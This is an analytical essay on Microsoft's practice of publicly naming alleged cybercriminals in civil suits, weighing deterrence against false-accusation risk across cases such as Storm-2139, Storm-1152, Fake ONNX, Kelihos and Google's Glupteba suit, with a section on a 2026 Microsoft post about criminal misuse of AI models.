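Hogan-Burney is more candid about the limits of disruption in interviews. In GZERO Media's *A cybercrime treaty proposed by…Russia?*, a podcast apparently recorded in 2022, she discussed the Trickbot botnet. Microsoft attacked it in October 2020 because of fears that ransomware could disrupt the US election. Trickbot's operators retaliated by attacking hospitals during the pandemic, to prove that their service still worked, and then rebuilt it. On the day of the interview, she could still see Trickbot servers running in Brazil, Bulgaria and Bangladesh. Getting a hosting company to take such servers down usually took about a day.

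She called this routine "advanced persistent disruption", a play on "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. In the November 2025 Afternoon Cyber Tea interview, she applied the idea to cybercrime in general. She said that earlier in her career, investigators could seize a criminal network's computers in the United States, identify the victims and move on to the next case, but that the networks are now so large that "there's no way that we are disrupting these networks in totality".

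In both interviews, she said arrests depend on the police. She told GZERO that some governments let cybercriminals operate from their territory, and that many police forces need better technical skills to collect and share digital evidence. In 2025, she described how Microsoft had worked with Indian federal police and a Japanese cybercrime centre on the call-centre fraud against older people in Japan. That work led to six arrests, and $1.3 million became available to return to victims. She did not mention publicly naming anyone in that case. She put more emphasis on tracing criminals' money, which she called one of the best things investigators can do.

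Neither interviewer challenged her views very hard or asked what happens if Microsoft accuses the wrong person. A Microsoft colleague conducted the 2025 interview, and GZERO made its series in partnership with the company. At the end of the 2025 interview, she said her colleagues' talent and progress in AI made her optimistic about cybersecurity, and did not mention lawsuits.

Her broadest support for public accusations is in Microsoft's October 2025 post *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*. She welcomed governments openly blaming foreign attackers and following up with indictments and sanctions, which she called steps towards "collective deterrence". But she was writing about hackers who work for states. A government can freeze a person's assets or issue an arrest warrant, while a company that names someone depends on a court or the police to act.

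### Her post on AI misuse

Hogan-Burney wrote Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* in May 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software. Her main concern was that criminals could use such models to find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. That misuse is different from the alleged conduct of Storm-2139, and she did not discuss sexual images or name any offenders.

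She recommended that developers test models for realistic misuse before release and give trusted defenders access first. She wrote that the organisations that deploy a model are often best placed to notice misuse after release, and that they should monitor it and share what they learn. She also asked governments to encourage companies to work together to "restrict access for identified threat actors".

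That last proposal requires identifying people but not naming them publicly, since companies could share a list privately. It would also do little against someone using a stolen API key, as Microsoft alleges happened in the Storm-2139 case, because the requests would appear to come from the paying customer. Her more basic advice, such as limiting what each account can do, is more relevant. She also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but an API key normally works without one.

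Microsoft (2026) has since listed this kind of theft, which it describes as stealing "AI serving capacity", among the ways attackers exploit AI. The list appears in its summary of the 2026 Digital Defense Report, an annual publication that Hogan-Burney's team produces.

### Microsoft's argument for naming the Storm-2139 defendants

In the February 2025 post, Microsoft said it was pursuing the four men by name to stop their conduct, continue dismantling the operation and deter others from misusing its AI. It also said that "unmasking" them would help "set a precedent". In her posts, Hogan-Burney agreed about deterrence and made an argument about anonymity that is close to Microsoft's point about unmasking, but she was more cautious about results.

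Naming the men probably did little to stop the alleged conduct. If the misuse stopped, the replacement of the keys and the seizure of the website are more likely causes than the blog post that named them several weeks later.

Microsoft cited infighting among suspected members as a sign of a "powerful deterrent impact", but the infighting began in January, before Microsoft had named the four defendants. It may show that people feared being identified, which would mean the threat of naming had some effect, but it does not show that anybody gave up crime.

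The word "precedent" is also doubtful. In law, a precedent is a court decision that later courts follow, not an accusation. The tactic was not new for Microsoft either, since the company had named a programmer in its suit over Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam, ten years before Hogan-Burney's ZLoader post (Microsoft, 2012). The Storm-2139 case was unusual because it involved the alleged misuse of a generative AI service.

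### What happened in comparable cases

Microsoft has named people in only a few well-documented cases, and most of the information about those cases comes from Microsoft. It also seized websites in these cases and often gave evidence to police, so the results don't show the effect of naming alone. The cases are still useful for seeing what a lawsuit against named people can lead to.

Microsoft won the Storm-1152 suit by default because the three men never responded. Judge Paul Engelmayer signed the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* on 29 August 2024, nearly nine months after the court first let Microsoft seize the websites. He accepted that emails and a public notice website had given the men fair warning, and that the court had power over the case, partly because the group had used a data centre and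 payment companies in New York.

The order forbids the men to create or sell fake accounts, a ban that an American court would struggle to enforce in Vietnam. Its more practical provisions require internet companies to keep the group's domains under Microsoft's control and to prevent the men from getting around the order. It does not award Microsoft any money.

Microsoft says its action cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, a substantial result if accurate. But Microsoft was also introducing a new CAPTCHA system with Arkose Labs, the security company that helped with the case. The seizures and the new CAPTCHA could explain the fall even if naming the defendants had no effect. Microsoft reported a criminal referral in 2023 but did not mention an arrest in its later account of the case.

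The Fake ONNX case had a more serious outcome for the person Microsoft named. The group sold phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fake login pages and other tools for stealing passwords. Microsoft seized 240 of its domains in November 2024 and publicly identified Abanoub Nady, an Egyptian, as its operator. In February 2026, Egypt's Economic Court sentenced Nady and other members to two to three years in prison and fined them about $30,000. This is the best example of a named person being punished in their own country, but Microsoft does not explain how the Egyptian case began, and evidence passed to the authorities may have mattered much more than the publicity.

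RaccoonO365 also sold phishing kits. Its customers stole at least 5,000 Microsoft passwords and other login details, and Microsoft seized 338 domains in September 2025. Nigerian police made arrests in December, but they named a different man as their main suspect from the one Microsoft had publicly called the leader three months earlier. Both men could have been involved, but the arrests are weak evidence that naming a person leads to that person's arrest.

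Microsoft has also had success without naming anyone. It says the operators of ZeroAccess, a botnet it attacked in 2013, abandoned the botnet after investigators kept tracing their new servers. Its account credits cooperation with European police and does not mention a named defendant.

A Google lawsuit shows what can happen when foreign defendants do appear. In December 2021, Google sued two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, over Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers. They missed the deadline to respond, then hired an American lawyer and contested the claims. They offered, through the lawyer, to hand over the keys to Bitcoin accounts connected with the botnet if Google paid them $1 million each and agreed not to report them to the police. In November 2022, Judge Denise Cote ruled against them to punish them for trying to mislead the court about the evidence.

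Google therefore won against defendants who had a chance to answer, but the court ruled against them without a trial, as a punishment for their behaviour in court. The judgment did not get rid of Glupteba. The following month, the security company Nozomi Networks reported that the botnet was spreading again.

### Objections to naming people

The Storm-1152 order shows that a court can act against the American companies that people in Iran or Vietnam rely on, even if a lawsuit in Virginia can do little to the people themselves. The Egyptian sentences show that a local court may act against them. Suspects can also be arrested when they travel. In 2017, at the request of the United States, Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, a Russian who later pleaded guilty to running Kelihos and other botnets, while he was on holiday in Barcelona.

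That arrest also suggests a disadvantage of naming people early, because a suspect who reads about himself in a Microsoft post may decide not to travel. Microsoft evidently sees this risk, since it kept the names of the two Americans in the Storm-2139 case secret.

The possibility of a false accusation is a more serious objection. The trade magazine CRN reported the ZLoader operation in *Microsoft Disrupts ZLoader Botnet After Getting Court Order*, but declined to repeat the man's name because no one had charged him with a crime. Microsoft usually protects the accused by letting them read its court papers and reply. For someone abroad, replying means paying an American lawyer and perhaps accepting the authority of a foreign court, so silence is not good evidence of guilt.

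The Kelihos suit shows that the danger is real. In January 2012, Microsoft alleged that the programmer it named had written the malware and used it to control and expand the botnet. The two sides settled that October, and Microsoft accepted that he had written code that ended up in Kelihos but had not operated the botnet. Six years later, Levashov admitted running it. The programmer could correct the record because he responded to the suit. If he had ignored it, as the Storm-1152 defendants ignored theirs, the court could have entered a judgment based on Microsoft's original account.

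Other people can also rebuild a service after its operators have been named. Hogan-Burney largely concedes this but argues for persistence, and Microsoft adds that each disruption forces criminals to rebuild "at greater risk and expense". Storm-1152 probably opened a replacement site after Microsoft had published its leaders' names. The order against the group covers Rockcaptcha.com, a CAPTCHA-solving site that was not in Hogan-Burney's 2023 announcement, and the judge had issued a supplementary injunction between the announcement and the order.

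Naming could still make rebuilding harder. A criminal can buy a new domain in minutes, but a new legal identity is difficult to get, and banks or employers may still find the accusation years later. This is a strong reason to expect some deterrence when the accusation is correct, but it also means a mistake would do serious harm to an innocent person.
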